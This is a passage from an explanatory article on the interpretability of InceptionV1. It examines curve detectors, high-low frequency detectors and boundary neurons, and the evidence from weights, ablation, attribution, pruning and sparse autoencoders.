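The inhibition probably also removes what the researchers call echoes, which are weak responses to curves turned by 180 degrees. The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a have echoes, while the ten in mixed3b have none. Suppose a small arch detector gives 1 for an arch and 0.3 for a bowl, and a small bowl detector does the reverse. A later neuron that only added the arch detector's output would still give 0.3 for a bowl. One that also subtracted the bowl detector's output would get 0.7 for an arch and −0.7 for a bowl, and the ReLU would set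 the negative value to zero.

Some conv2d2 neurons also respond most strongly to several nested curves of the same orientation and increasing radius. The researchers believe these neurons help later curve detectors detect curves across a wide range of sizes.

A different method, applied to a circle detector in another convolutional network, supports the idea that the pieces are separate parts. *Pruning* means deleting weights, in this case as many as possible while preserving one neuron's responses to a chosen set of images. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) found that arcs at different rotations left subcircuits with distinct weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared a subcircuit. To check whether the method would produce separate subcircuits for any two sets of images, the researchers randomly split the images for another neuron, which responds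 to terriers and metal cylinders. The two resulting subcircuits overlapped almost completely.

The chain from lines to curves isn't specific to convolution, since *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar one in a vision transformer. Ten separate neurons may not be the best way to divide up curve detection, because *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats them as fragments of a single continuous code for orientation.

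### How well do the ten neurons fit the description?

Researchers have examined curve detectors more thoroughly than any other neurons in this line of work, and have tested them at ordinary levels of activation. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Curve Detectors*, sorted over 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The photographs came from every level of activation of the curve detector mixed3b 379. His labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves producing the highest activations.

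Strong responses are rare, however. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images behind those weak responses had no curve that Cammarata had noticed. To decide how much this matters, the researchers weighted each level of activation a by how often it occurs, p(a), and asked what share of the neuron's average output,

E[a] = ∫ a p(a) da,

came from each kind of image. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%.

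The researchers attribute the large remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They have some evidence of labelling errors, because when they visualised which mixed3a neurons had caused the response, many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves. Even so, 55% is a modest figure for the best-studied neuron in the network.

The best artificial curves excite these neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average, but a barely visible change in orientation or curvature can shift the response by several standard deviations.

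### Setting the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the hardest test the researchers set themselves, which was to rebuild the curve detectors without training. They set the weights of an artificial network using their understanding of the circuit. According to the Alignment Newsletter, one author chose the weights without looking at the original network. This approach, which programmers call a clean-room reimplementation, prevents anyone from copying details whose purpose they don't understand.

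*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes hundreds of neurons over five layers, with about 50,000 parameters that a small Python program fills in. The program can generate so many weights because most of them are rotated copies of one another. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, which would leave the equivalent of roughly a thousand weights.

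The researchers then showed both networks artificial curves of varying radius and orientation. The hand-made neurons approximated the natural ones across the range but, unlike them, were not robust to colours and textures.

The result shows that the proposed algorithm, which combines oriented pieces along an arc with inhibition from the opposite orientation, is sufficient to produce neurons that respond to curves in nearly the way InceptionV1's do. Building the network exposes missing steps that a verbal account could hide, because the network doesn't work without them. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems".

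This comparison is less decisive about what else the natural neurons do. The design was made for plain curves, so agreement on those images is weak evidence about photographs. Its failure on colour and texture suggests that the trained network uses some of its remaining weights to make curve detection work on real surfaces. The many small connections may matter for this, even if they look like clutter in a diagram.

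### What would the same test require for frequency contrast?

*Zoom In* gives seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues write that all seven can be used on high-low frequency detectors "with some tweaking". The published work on the two families is not equally complete.

| Kind of evidence | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | Yes | Yes |
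| Photographs | From every level of activation, for one neuron | The strongest responses, for one neuron |
| Artificial patterns | Orientation, radius, colour, fill and corners | Orientation and frequency ratio |
| Rotated photographs | Yes | None reported |
| Weights from earlier neurons | Yes | Yes |
| Weights to later neurons | Yes | Yes |
| Weights set by hand | Yes | None reported |

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no hand-set version of the circuit. The last step of one would be easy to write. Let θ_k be the direction in which detector k expects the high frequencies, and let d = (d_x, d_y) be a position in its 3×3 filter, with each coordinate −1, 0 or 1. The weights for the high-frequency and low-frequency groups could be

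W_HF[k, d] = g(d) (d_x cos θ_k + d_y sin θ_k)

W_LF[k, d] = −W_HF[k, d],

where g is 1 at the corners of the filter and 2 elsewhere. For θ_k = 0 this gives the columns −1, −2, −1 and +1, +2, +1 of a Sobel filter, which resemble the pattern in the natural weights. Fifteen detectors spaced 24 degrees apart would need 15 × 9 × 2 = 270 weights, all from this one formula.

The earlier layers would take more work to design. Conv2d0 and conv2d1 would have to supply complex Gabor neurons that detect fine stripes at several orientations. Conv2d2 would then pool all the orientations over a small neighbourhood to produce the high-frequency group. The low-frequency group is harder to design because the filters of conv2d0 are only 7 pixels wide, and a low-frequency wave looks like a gentle brightness gradient within them. The group would also have to avoid responding to fine texture, which contains brightness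 gradients too.

This design is explicit enough to test. As the image turns away from a detector's preferred direction by an angle α, the sum from these weights falls roughly as cos α. The detector would fire over a range of 180 degrees if the constant were zero, and 120 degrees if it subtracted half the maximum. The researchers have already measured the natural tuning curves, so anyone could check whether some constant reproduces their width. If none did, the circuit would need something beyond two opposed groups of inputs.

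The hand-made detectors would at least have to match the natural ones on the existing gratings, since the formula was designed for those images. The comparison should also include plain edges, coloured patches and textures that differ only in contrast. A version without colour weights would presumably miss the slight response to green and magenta, and the size of the error would show how much that response matters. The last step would be to replace the natural detectors in InceptionV1 with the hand-made ones and check whether neurons 276, 345 and 365 still respond to the same photographs.

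## Is reading the weights enough to establish the circuit?

The evidence that frequency contrast helps to detect boundaries comes mostly from the network's weights. The claim that high-low frequency detectors feed the boundary neuron mixed3b 345 could mean that large weights connect them, that the detectors drive the neuron on real photographs, or that the classifier's decisions depend on them. A network could have the large weights even if the other two claims were false.

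| Claim | What would show it | Published evidence for the fifteen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Large weights connect them to neuron 345 | Reading the weights | Direct |
| They drive neuron 345 on photographs | Measuring or removing their contribution | Indirect |
| The classifier's decisions depend on them | Removing them and testing the classifier | None |

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* supports the claim about weights well. It shows that, on photographs, mixed3a 136 fires along the outlines of sharp objects, where a boundary neuron should fire too. It doesn't measure how much of neuron 345's response comes from mixed3a 136, or test the classifier's decisions. No published study appears to have silenced the fifteen detectors to see what changes.

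*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, to distinguish examples of high-low frequency contrast from images that strongly excited 57 boundary or curve detectors. The probes could tell them apart, so a network can hold information about frequency contrast that differs from information about boundaries. As with Sanghavi's classifiers, though, this doesn't show that the network uses the information.

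### How a large weight can mislead

Each input adds its weight multiplied by its activation to a neuron's sum, so an input that rarely fires adds little on average. A hypothetical boundary neuron might have three inputs, each with an output of 1 when active and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Weight | Natural patches in which it is active | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency contrast | 3 | 2% | 0.06 |
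| Colour contrast | 2 | 17% | 0.34 |
| Brightness edge | 1 | 60% | 0.60 |

The input with the largest weight contributes least on average, so ranking the inputs by weight reverses their order of contribution. The average can also mislead. In the few patches with a frequency contrast, that input adds 3, as much as the other two could add together, so it might determine the response to a blurred background while contributing little on average. Schubert and colleagues do not report how often the fifteen detectors fire on photographs.

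A single weight can also mislead when inputs are correlated. If frequency contrast has a weight of +3, and a texture input that almost always fires in the same places has a weight of −2.5, the pair adds only 0.5. Looking at the first weight alone would overestimate the combined effect sixfold. The high-low frequency detectors may well have correlated partners, since a sharp brightness edge could excite both them and the edge detectors.

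The path from a detector to neuron 345 is also nonlinear, because it passes through the mixtures of the 5×5 branch and their ReLUs. If a mixture's sum is well below zero on an image, a small change in the detector's output has no effect through that mixture, however large the expanded weight is.

### Removing a neuron or a connection

Ablation tests what a neuron does by taking its signal away:

1. Run the network on an image and record the target's response, y. The target might be neuron 345 or the score of the correct class.
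2. Run it again, but replace the chosen neuron's output with a fixed value, often zero, at every position.
3. Record the new response, y′. The effect of the neuron on this image is y − y′.
4. Repeat with many images, and with other neurons for comparison.

Ablating a connection replaces the signal to one target only, while the rest of the network receives the original. For neuron 345 this takes an extra step, because all 96 neurons in its branch share the same mixtures. A researcher would have to calculate a second copy of the mixtures without the detector's signal and pass that copy to neuron 345 alone.

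The effects of separate ablations need not add up to the response. The toy boundary neuron from earlier computes ReLU(F + E + C − 1.8), where F is frequency contrast, E a brightness edge and C a colour contrast. For the sharp bird, with F = 1.6 and E = C = 1, its output is 1.8. Removing F alone lowers the output by 1.6, and removing E or C alone lowers it by 1. These effects total 3.6, twice the output, so we can't treat them as shares of the response.

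Ablation can also make a useful neuron look useless. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing one readable unit from a language model changed its predictions negligibly, by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to training having spread the same feature over many units. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors together cover 360 degrees, and if neighbours overlap, one could partly compensate for the loss of another. An experiment should therefore silence all fifteen at once.

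The value that replaces a neuron's output also matters. Setting the output to zero removes the signal, while using the neuron's average leaves a constant signal that no longer depends on the image. The value can also come from a different image. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska (2026) does this for vision transformers by removing the object from a photograph, filling the gap, and using activations from the altered copy on every connection outside the candidate circuit. For frequency contrast, a suitable copy would show the same hummingbird against a garden in focus.

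### Attributing a response to its inputs

Ablating every neuron in turn takes many runs. Attribution estimates the effects of all of them at once, from the slope of the target's response:

contribution of neuron k = a_k × ∂y/∂a_k,

where a_k is the neuron's activation. If the path were linear, this would be exactly the weight times the activation. With a ReLU it can be wrong. When the toy neuron's bird has a brightness edge but no colour contrast, the output is 0.8. The slope is 1, so the formula credits frequency contrast with 1.6, though removing it can lower the output by only 0.8.

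Integrated gradients, a more careful version, averages the slope while all the inputs rise together from zero to their actual values. The toy neuron outputs zero for the first 69% of that rise, so frequency contrast gets 1.6 × 0.31 ≈ 0.49 and the edge gets 0.31, which do add up to 0.8.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues applied integrated gradients to ResNet-50 with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and grouped channels that contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. They also found that a highly active channel can lower the score of the network's chosen class. In early layers, the channels that raised this score most in some places tended to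 lower it most in others. If the same is true of mixed3a, the fifteen detectors might each have large effects that partly cancel in the final score.

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) compared attribution directly with weights in InceptionV1. They trained the network further on composite pictures, each showing two objects from ten ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. For each object, they chose a set of neurons in the last three layers at random, by largest weights, by strongest activation, or by attribution between neighbouring layers. They then blocked the signal between the chosen neurons in the first two of these layers and left the other neurons' activations unchanged.

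Blocking the neurons with the largest weights had a negligible effect on classification, much like blocking random ones. Blocking the most active neurons had a significant effect, and blocking those chosen by attribution had a much greater one. This is the most direct evidence against treating large weights as proof of influence. The comparison slightly disadvantages ranking by weight, which doesn't use the 25 example images per object that attribution used. Schubert and colleagues also used weights differently, to connect neurons whose responses they had already studied.

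In another test, on the original task of recognising cars, attribution recovered all four neurons of a circuit the Circuits researchers had found by reading weights. It also found car neurons they had not listed. So by reading weights they had found real parts of the computation, but not all of it.

A later study of InceptionV1, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), describes a way to trace circuits by ablation, which involves removing the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to one feature and finding the direction in the next layer that changes most. In its example circuit, the 5×5 branches of successive layers seem to connect. The high-low frequency detectors are in a 3×3 branch and neuron 345 is in a 5×5 branch, so the same method could show how much signal passes between these branches.

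### Pruning a network down to one feature

In the circle detector study described earlier, *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez pruned kernels. A kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one channel to one filter. The pruning procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a target filter and a set of images.
2. Score every kernel that can affect the target. One of their scores averages |a × ∂f/∂a| over all positions, where a is the kernel's output and f the target's response, and adds up the result over the images.
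3. Keep the highest-scoring kernels and set the others to zero, without any retraining.
4. Correlate the target's responses in the pruned network with its original responses.

They did this for 60 filters in each of five networks: AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet-18 and a version of AlexNet they had trained to have fewer large weights. They scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet images and tried 13 levels of pruning, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the relevant kernels. Three scores based on slopes performed about equally well, and using any of them preserved responses better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights.

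Pruning made some circuits very small. Of the 12,864 kernels feeding one filter in AlexNet's third layer, 13 were enough to produce responses closely correlated with the original ones. The strongest path through those 13 mostly detected a magenta dot at the middle right of the window, although the filter's visualization suggested something complicated. But filters varied a great deal, and the responses of many deteriorated quickly as more kernels were removed.

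The study has no example of a boundary detector or a frequency-contrast detector. It left out the first two convolutional layers to look for circuits with several stages, and Entezari and Bair had found their blur-boundary units in AlexNet's second layer. The nearest case is the circle detector. Right-angled corners inhibited it, and different kernels caused the inhibition depending on the corner's angle. The two corner circuits tested overlapped by less than 10%. This is good evidence that inhibition by the wrong shape can have its own wiring, as Schubert and colleagues propose for the double boundary neuron mixed3b 314.

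A small pruned circuit shows that certain connections are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. If edge detectors and high-low frequency detectors usually fire together, pruning might discard either family and still preserve neuron 345's responses to most photographs. To reveal the loss, the test images would need to include boundaries where only one of the two families fires.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes automated circuit discovery as a method that works backwards from the output, testing connections one after another and discarding each one whose ablation barely changes the result. The connections are tested in sequence because their separate effects are a poor guide to what a group does. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the effect of removing each of 604 types of connection in ten simulations of the fruit fly's motion vision. Even when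 connections were ranked by these measured effects, a simulation needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce at least six of eight test responses.

Dhawan also compared attribution scores with the measured effects. Scores designed for replacement with zero had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with the effects of replacement with an average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores designed for replacement with an average reached 0.87. Both kinds of score identified the most important connections well, so the mismatch mainly made the estimates of how much each connection mattered less accurate.

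### The case for weights

Ablation, attribution and pruning all depend on a choice of images, which can change the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, argue that replacing a few photographs of crocodiles with others can produce a noticeably different "crocodile circuit". To address this, they repeat the search 1,000 times, dropping each image with a probability of 60%, and keep only the components selected in more than 95% of runs.

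In ResNet-101, the resulting circuits kept 34% of the channels and correctly classified 95% of the images of their own class. Ordinary circuits kept 70% of the channels and classified 83% correctly. The complete network scored only 78%, which suggests some caution about the measure. Each test uses images of a single class, so a damaged network that favours that class will score well. The stability guarantee is also modest in these tests, since it covers adding, removing or replacing one image.

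The weights do not depend on which images are tested. They define the computation the network performs on every image, including those outside any test set. Connections that matter only for rare scenes are as visible in the weights as those that matter for common ones. Inhibition is visible too, whereas a list of the images that most excite a neuron would hide it. Weights can also yield a testable explanation, as the hand-written curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* show.

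It is hard to tell from the weights alone which ones matter. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights in three image classifiers by size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings, so a weight's size is some guide to its importance. Chen and colleagues note that the accuracy ranking is noisy in large networks, where a single weight hardly changes anything. Their result is therefore little help in judging a consistent pattern across fifteen neurons, like the one Schubert and colleagues found.

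Chris Olah has since become more cautious about reading weights in language models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference weights a central issue for understanding a whole model. Interference weights are connections that arise because features share neurons, and they do not serve the computation they seem to belong to. Avoiding them was the main reason Olah's team turned to attribution on particular examples. Later work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on language models, found both helpful and harmful weights at every size in a small model, so a size threshold does not separate them.

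That result concerns weights between features in a transformer, and InceptionV1's early layers may have less of this problem. The detectors' weights are arranged in an orderly way by angle, which would be hard to explain as interference. This is good evidence that the connections are not accidental, but it doesn't show how much they contribute on a typical photograph.

### An experiment that would settle it

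The experiment would measure neuron 345 and the other boundary neurons that Schubert and colleagues describe, before and after silencing all fifteen detectors. The test patches should come from photographs on which people have drawn object outlines, like those Martin and colleagues used. A separate program would measure the brightness edge and frequency contrast in each patch, so the researchers could compare boundaries with both cues, only one, or neither.

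The toy boundary neuron shows what to look for. Silencing the detectors sets F to zero.

| Boundary | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bird, blurred garden, brightness edge and colour contrast | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, without a brightness edge | 0.8 | 0 |
| Smooth red cup, smooth blue wall | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If frequency contrast is a separate cue, ablating the frequency-contrast detectors should reduce the real neuron's response most where the two sides of a boundary differ in texture, including where they are equally bright, and reduce it little at the cup. If the detectors mainly duplicate the signal from edge detectors, the response to the cup should fall as well, and the neuron would respond weakly to boundaries without a brightness edge even before the ablation.

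Any large disturbance might weaken neuron 345, so the experiment needs controls. Each control would silence fifteen other neurons from the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, matched to the frequency-contrast detectors for their average output on the test patches and the size of their weights to neuron 345. A hundred such groups would show how much loss to expect from the disturbance alone. The experiment would support the circuit if silencing the frequency-contrast detectors weakened neuron 345 mainly on patches with a frequency contrast, and silencing the control groups did not. Silencing the edge detectors should weaken it mainly on patches without a frequency contrast. The researchers should repeat the test with each silenced neuron's output set to its average over other photographs instead of zero.

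To find out whether the network's decisions depend on the detectors, researchers would run the same ablation and measure its effect on the final answer. They would compare the loss of accuracy on photographs with blurred backgrounds to the loss on photographs in focus throughout. A loss would still not prove that boundary detection was responsible, because the texture neuron 276 and the hourglass neuron 365 would lose their inputs too. Dhawan met a similar problem in the fly simulations. Silencing eight types of motion cell badly disrupted the output in 40 of 50 trained models, but those cells also made up eight of the 34 direct inputs to the final stage.

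A further run should therefore cut only the connections from the detectors to the boundary neurons. If accuracy on blurred backgrounds fell by nearly as much as before, the boundary neurons would account for most of the effect. If the boundary neurons responded less but accuracy stayed the same, the detectors would drive those neurons, but classification would not depend on it, perhaps because later layers can recognise the bird from its feathers alone.

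## Are single neurons the right parts to describe the circuit with?

The ablation experiment described above would silence some neurons and record others, which assumes that the circuit's parts are neurons. That assumption is doubtful for mixed3b 376, one of the four boundary detectors that Schubert and colleagues compared. It responds to boundaries but prefers fur on one side, and a sparse autoencoder has split it into two features. If the network really uses two features there, we can't determine which of them a high-low frequency detector feeds from its weight to neuron 376.

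### Superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to things that seem unrelated, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network uses combinations of neurons to represent more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a layer has five neurons and represents each feature by activating two of them. There are ten possible pairs, so the layer can represent ten features. Each neuron belongs to four pairs, so it responds to four features, which may be unrelated. The scheme works only if the features are rare. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the feature for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, and a later layer can't distinguish this from the feature for neurons 1 and 3 occurring together with the feature for neurons 2 and 4.

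Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if one neuron computes a + b and another computes a − b, where a and b are features, each neuron responds to both features even though there are only as many features as neurons.

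### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one position in an image. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,

where b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is present. The strength is usually a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU,

f_i(x) = ReLU( e_i · x + c_i ).

Training adjusts b, d_i, e_i and c_i to make

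‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

as small as possible, where x̂ is the approximation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a cost for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each x with only a few. In the five-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would find ten directions, one for each pair.

The researcher chooses the number of directions and the size of λ, and both choices affect which features appear. An autoencoder with more directions can assign separate ones to closely related things.

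### What happened to the curve and boundary neurons

Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* re-examined the layers that the Circuits researchers had described neuron by neuron. For mixed3b, Gorton trained an autoencoder on the 96 neurons of the 5×5 branch, giving it eight times as many directions as there were neurons. To interpret a feature, Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activation instead of only those that activated it most strongly.

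Some features were clearer than any single neuron. The Circuits researchers had been unable to classify neuron 44 of conv2d1, for example. The autoencoder separated it into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

Some curve-detecting features closely matched known neurons, while others filled several gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations. The network may already have responded to curves in those gaps, because a curve halfway between two neurons' preferred orientations can excite both moderately. The autoencoder gives that combination its own direction.

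The "double curve" neuron mixed3b 359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the maximum response of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum responses of the two single-curve features grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion, because a larger λ increases the penalty for describing one curve with two overlapping features.

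Neuron 376 appears to split into a generic boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. This is weaker evidence of superposition than the double curve, because fur boundaries are a type of boundary. The autoencoder may have separated two unrelated uses of the neuron, or it may have divided one category into a general case and a common special case. Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to show how common such splits are.

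### What the split does to a circuit drawn with neuron 376

Suppose that neuron 376 has a companion neuron that responds only to furry boundaries. If p is the strength of a plain boundary and q that of a furry one, the two neurons give

neuron 376 = p + q

companion = q.

Neuron 376 gives the same output for either kind of boundary. Only the companion's output distinguishes them, since q is that output and p is the difference between the two neurons' outputs. In the invented cases below, a frequency contrast always raises neuron 376's output by 3, but its effect on the companion's output varies.

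| Effect on neuron 376 | Effect on the companion | Effect on the plain feature | Effect on the furry feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The weight to neuron 376 is the same in every row, yet it can serve either feature or both. To find out which, a researcher would combine the weights to all the neurons that contribute to a feature. As long as those neurons are active, the effective weight from detector k to feature i is

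V[i, k, d] = Σ_j e_i[j] W[j, k, d],

where j runs over the neurons and d over positions in the filter. Nobody seems to have published these weights for the high-low frequency detectors.

In Schubert and colleagues' comparison, the detectors' weights to neuron 376 depend on the angle of the contrast but hardly on its polarity, so they don't indicate which side the fur is on. The neuron's preference for one side probably comes from other inputs, such as neurons that respond to fur. If so, frequency contrast would contribute mainly to what the two features have in common, and the original description of neuron 376 as a boundary detector would be incomplete but not wrong.

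### Features that spread across branches

The companion neuron might not even be in the same branch. Parallel branches of a layer often develop different kinds of neurons, a pattern researchers call branch specialisation. In mixed3b, for example, the curve detectors are concentrated in the 5×5 branch. Gorton therefore expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best, and trained on one branch at a time to save computation.

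A later experiment, which Gorton added to the paper, contradicted this. An autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b found no feature that lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. That branch has about 20% of the layer's neurons, so a feature spread evenly over the layer would have about 20% of its weight there. The most specialised feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, and others had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most specialised, but many features seemed to spread across branches.

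The features Gorton had already found remain valid, but a single-branch autoencoder misses any part of a feature that lies in another branch. The split of neuron 376 comes from the single-branch version. Schubert and colleagues' fourth boundary neuron, mixed3b 151, is in the 3×3 branch, so it could contribute to the same boundary features as the other three, and a single-branch autoencoder would not show this.

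Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* extended this work to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, training on whole layers for this reason. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations at each position (here k = 32) and sets the rest to zero, so it has no λ. Bozoukov chose it partly because ordinary sparse autoencoders can end up with many features that never activate.

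The 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c seemed to specialise in animals facing a particular way or appearing in a particular part of the picture, and a 1×1 branch of mixed4d in colour. In mixed4d, features for animal parts had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, which has only 64 of the layer's 528 neurons. An even spread would put 12% there, but about half of each feature's weight lies outside the branch. These examples show a tendency, but they aren't a full count of each layer's features. They also start one layer after the boundary detectors, so they don't show how widely a boundary feature in mixed3b is spread.

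### One block for every curve

A sparse autoencoder can also divide something that is continuous. A curve can have any orientation, but an autoencoder that represents each feature by one direction has to cover the circle with many separate features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues replace single directions with blocks of directions:

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g.

Here D_g is a block of several directions, and z_g is a list of coordinates within it. Only a few blocks are active at a time. The length of z_g gives the strength of the feature, and the coordinates specify which version is present.

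The first test of the block method used artificial data with known parts, including circles, spheres and other curved shapes. Its three versions recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each part, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The test favoured the block method because the data followed the structure it assumes.

In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation. The neurons and Gorton's features each cover part of the circle, while this block covers all of it. Fel and colleagues then turned an artificial curve through a full circle and split the block's output, m(θ), into Fourier modes:

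m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω ( p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ ),

where θ is the orientation, ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and m₀, p_ω and q_ω are fixed lists of numbers. Mode ω repeats ω times as the curve makes one full turn. The first three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

The second mode ignores a 180-degree flip because

cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos(2θ + 360°) = cos 2θ.

The second mode stays the same when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, because cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos 2θ and the same holds for the sine. It therefore records how a curve is tilted but not whether it opens upwards or downwards. The first mode changes sign under the same rotation, since cos(θ + 180°) = −cos θ, and the third mode repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest that neurons which respond equally to a curve and its flipped version are responding to the second mode. This is another possible explanation for some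 neurons that looked like mixtures of two unrelated curves.

Fourier modes can describe any repeating signal, so the researchers checked that the higher modes were not just noise. They fed the same block a signal containing only the first mode plus random noise.

| Signal | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's raw response to the curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
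| The block's output for that response | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| The block's output for mode 1 plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The higher modes are clearly real, and the raw response contains even more of them than the block's output. But they don't prove that the network uses the block as a unit. A family of neurons with narrow tuning curves would also produce higher modes, because one slow wave can't form a narrow peak. The modes and the individual neurons are two descriptions of the same activity, and we can't choose between them from the variance alone.

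### The same analysis for frequency contrast

The high-low frequency detectors are an obvious next case, because they also cover a full circle and feed neurons that ignore a 180-degree flip. No published study appears to have analysed them in this way. In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues looked only at curves. Gorton's autoencoder for mixed3a covered the branch that contains the fifteen detectors, but the paper doesn't discuss them.

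The idealised detectors with hand-set weights from earlier, whose sums follow a cosine, give a prediction. If the detectors are evenly spaced and have identical tuning curves, mode ω has a share of

a_ω² / (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

of the family's variance, where a_ω is the strength of that mode in one tuning curve. Calculating this for the two constants considered earlier gives the following shares.

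| Constant subtracted | Range over which a detector fires | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180° | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| Half the maximum | 120° | 61% | 30% | 8% |

A boundary neuron that adds two detectors of opposite polarity receives h(θ) + h(θ + 180°), where h is the tuning curve. The odd modes cancel and the even modes double, leaving almost entirely the second mode. In these terms, the boundary neuron mixed3b 345 responds to the second mode of frequency contrast. Without the ReLU, each tuning curve would be a plain cosine, which has no second mode.

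Researchers could test the prediction by recording all fifteen detectors while rotating the gratings that Schubert and colleagues used. The real shares will differ somewhat from the predicted ones, since the detectors may not be evenly spaced or equally strong.

A related method could compare the detectors with the boundary neurons. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a dictionary on mixed3b's responses to rotated and mirrored copies of the same photographs. Each feature has one set of activations for each of 16 rotations and their mirror images, and comparing these sets shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, but a line feature also matched after half a turn. A boundary neuron that ignores polarity should also match after half a turn, while a high-low frequency detector should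 need a full turn. Gorton cites the detectors as a known rotating family, but they are in mixed3a, one layer before the one Gorton analysed.

### Plausible features from random networks

Features that make sense to people don't always reflect something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, its judgments were about as accurate for features from the random networks as for those from the trained ones.

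Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens (words or parts of words). Unlike features from trained networks, they did not become more complex in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text already has a sparse structure, which a random network can preserve or even amplify. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that feature attribution, probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks.

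Photographs contain structure such as edges and textures, so an autoencoder trained on an InceptionV1 with random weights might also produce features that look reasonable. Neither Gorton's study of the early layers nor Bozoukov's study of the later ones included a random network for comparison. The new curve features have better support than most, because they respond in an orderly way to artificial curves and some match well-studied neurons. The evidence for the split of neuron 376 comes from photographs and visualizations, so it needs the comparison more.

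### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Structuring Sparsity*, argued in October 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay offering a working hypothesis, Cammarata writes that superposition was the wrong explanation for why InceptionV1's deep layers were hard to read. Cammarata attributes the difficulty to flaws in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. After retraining the network with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

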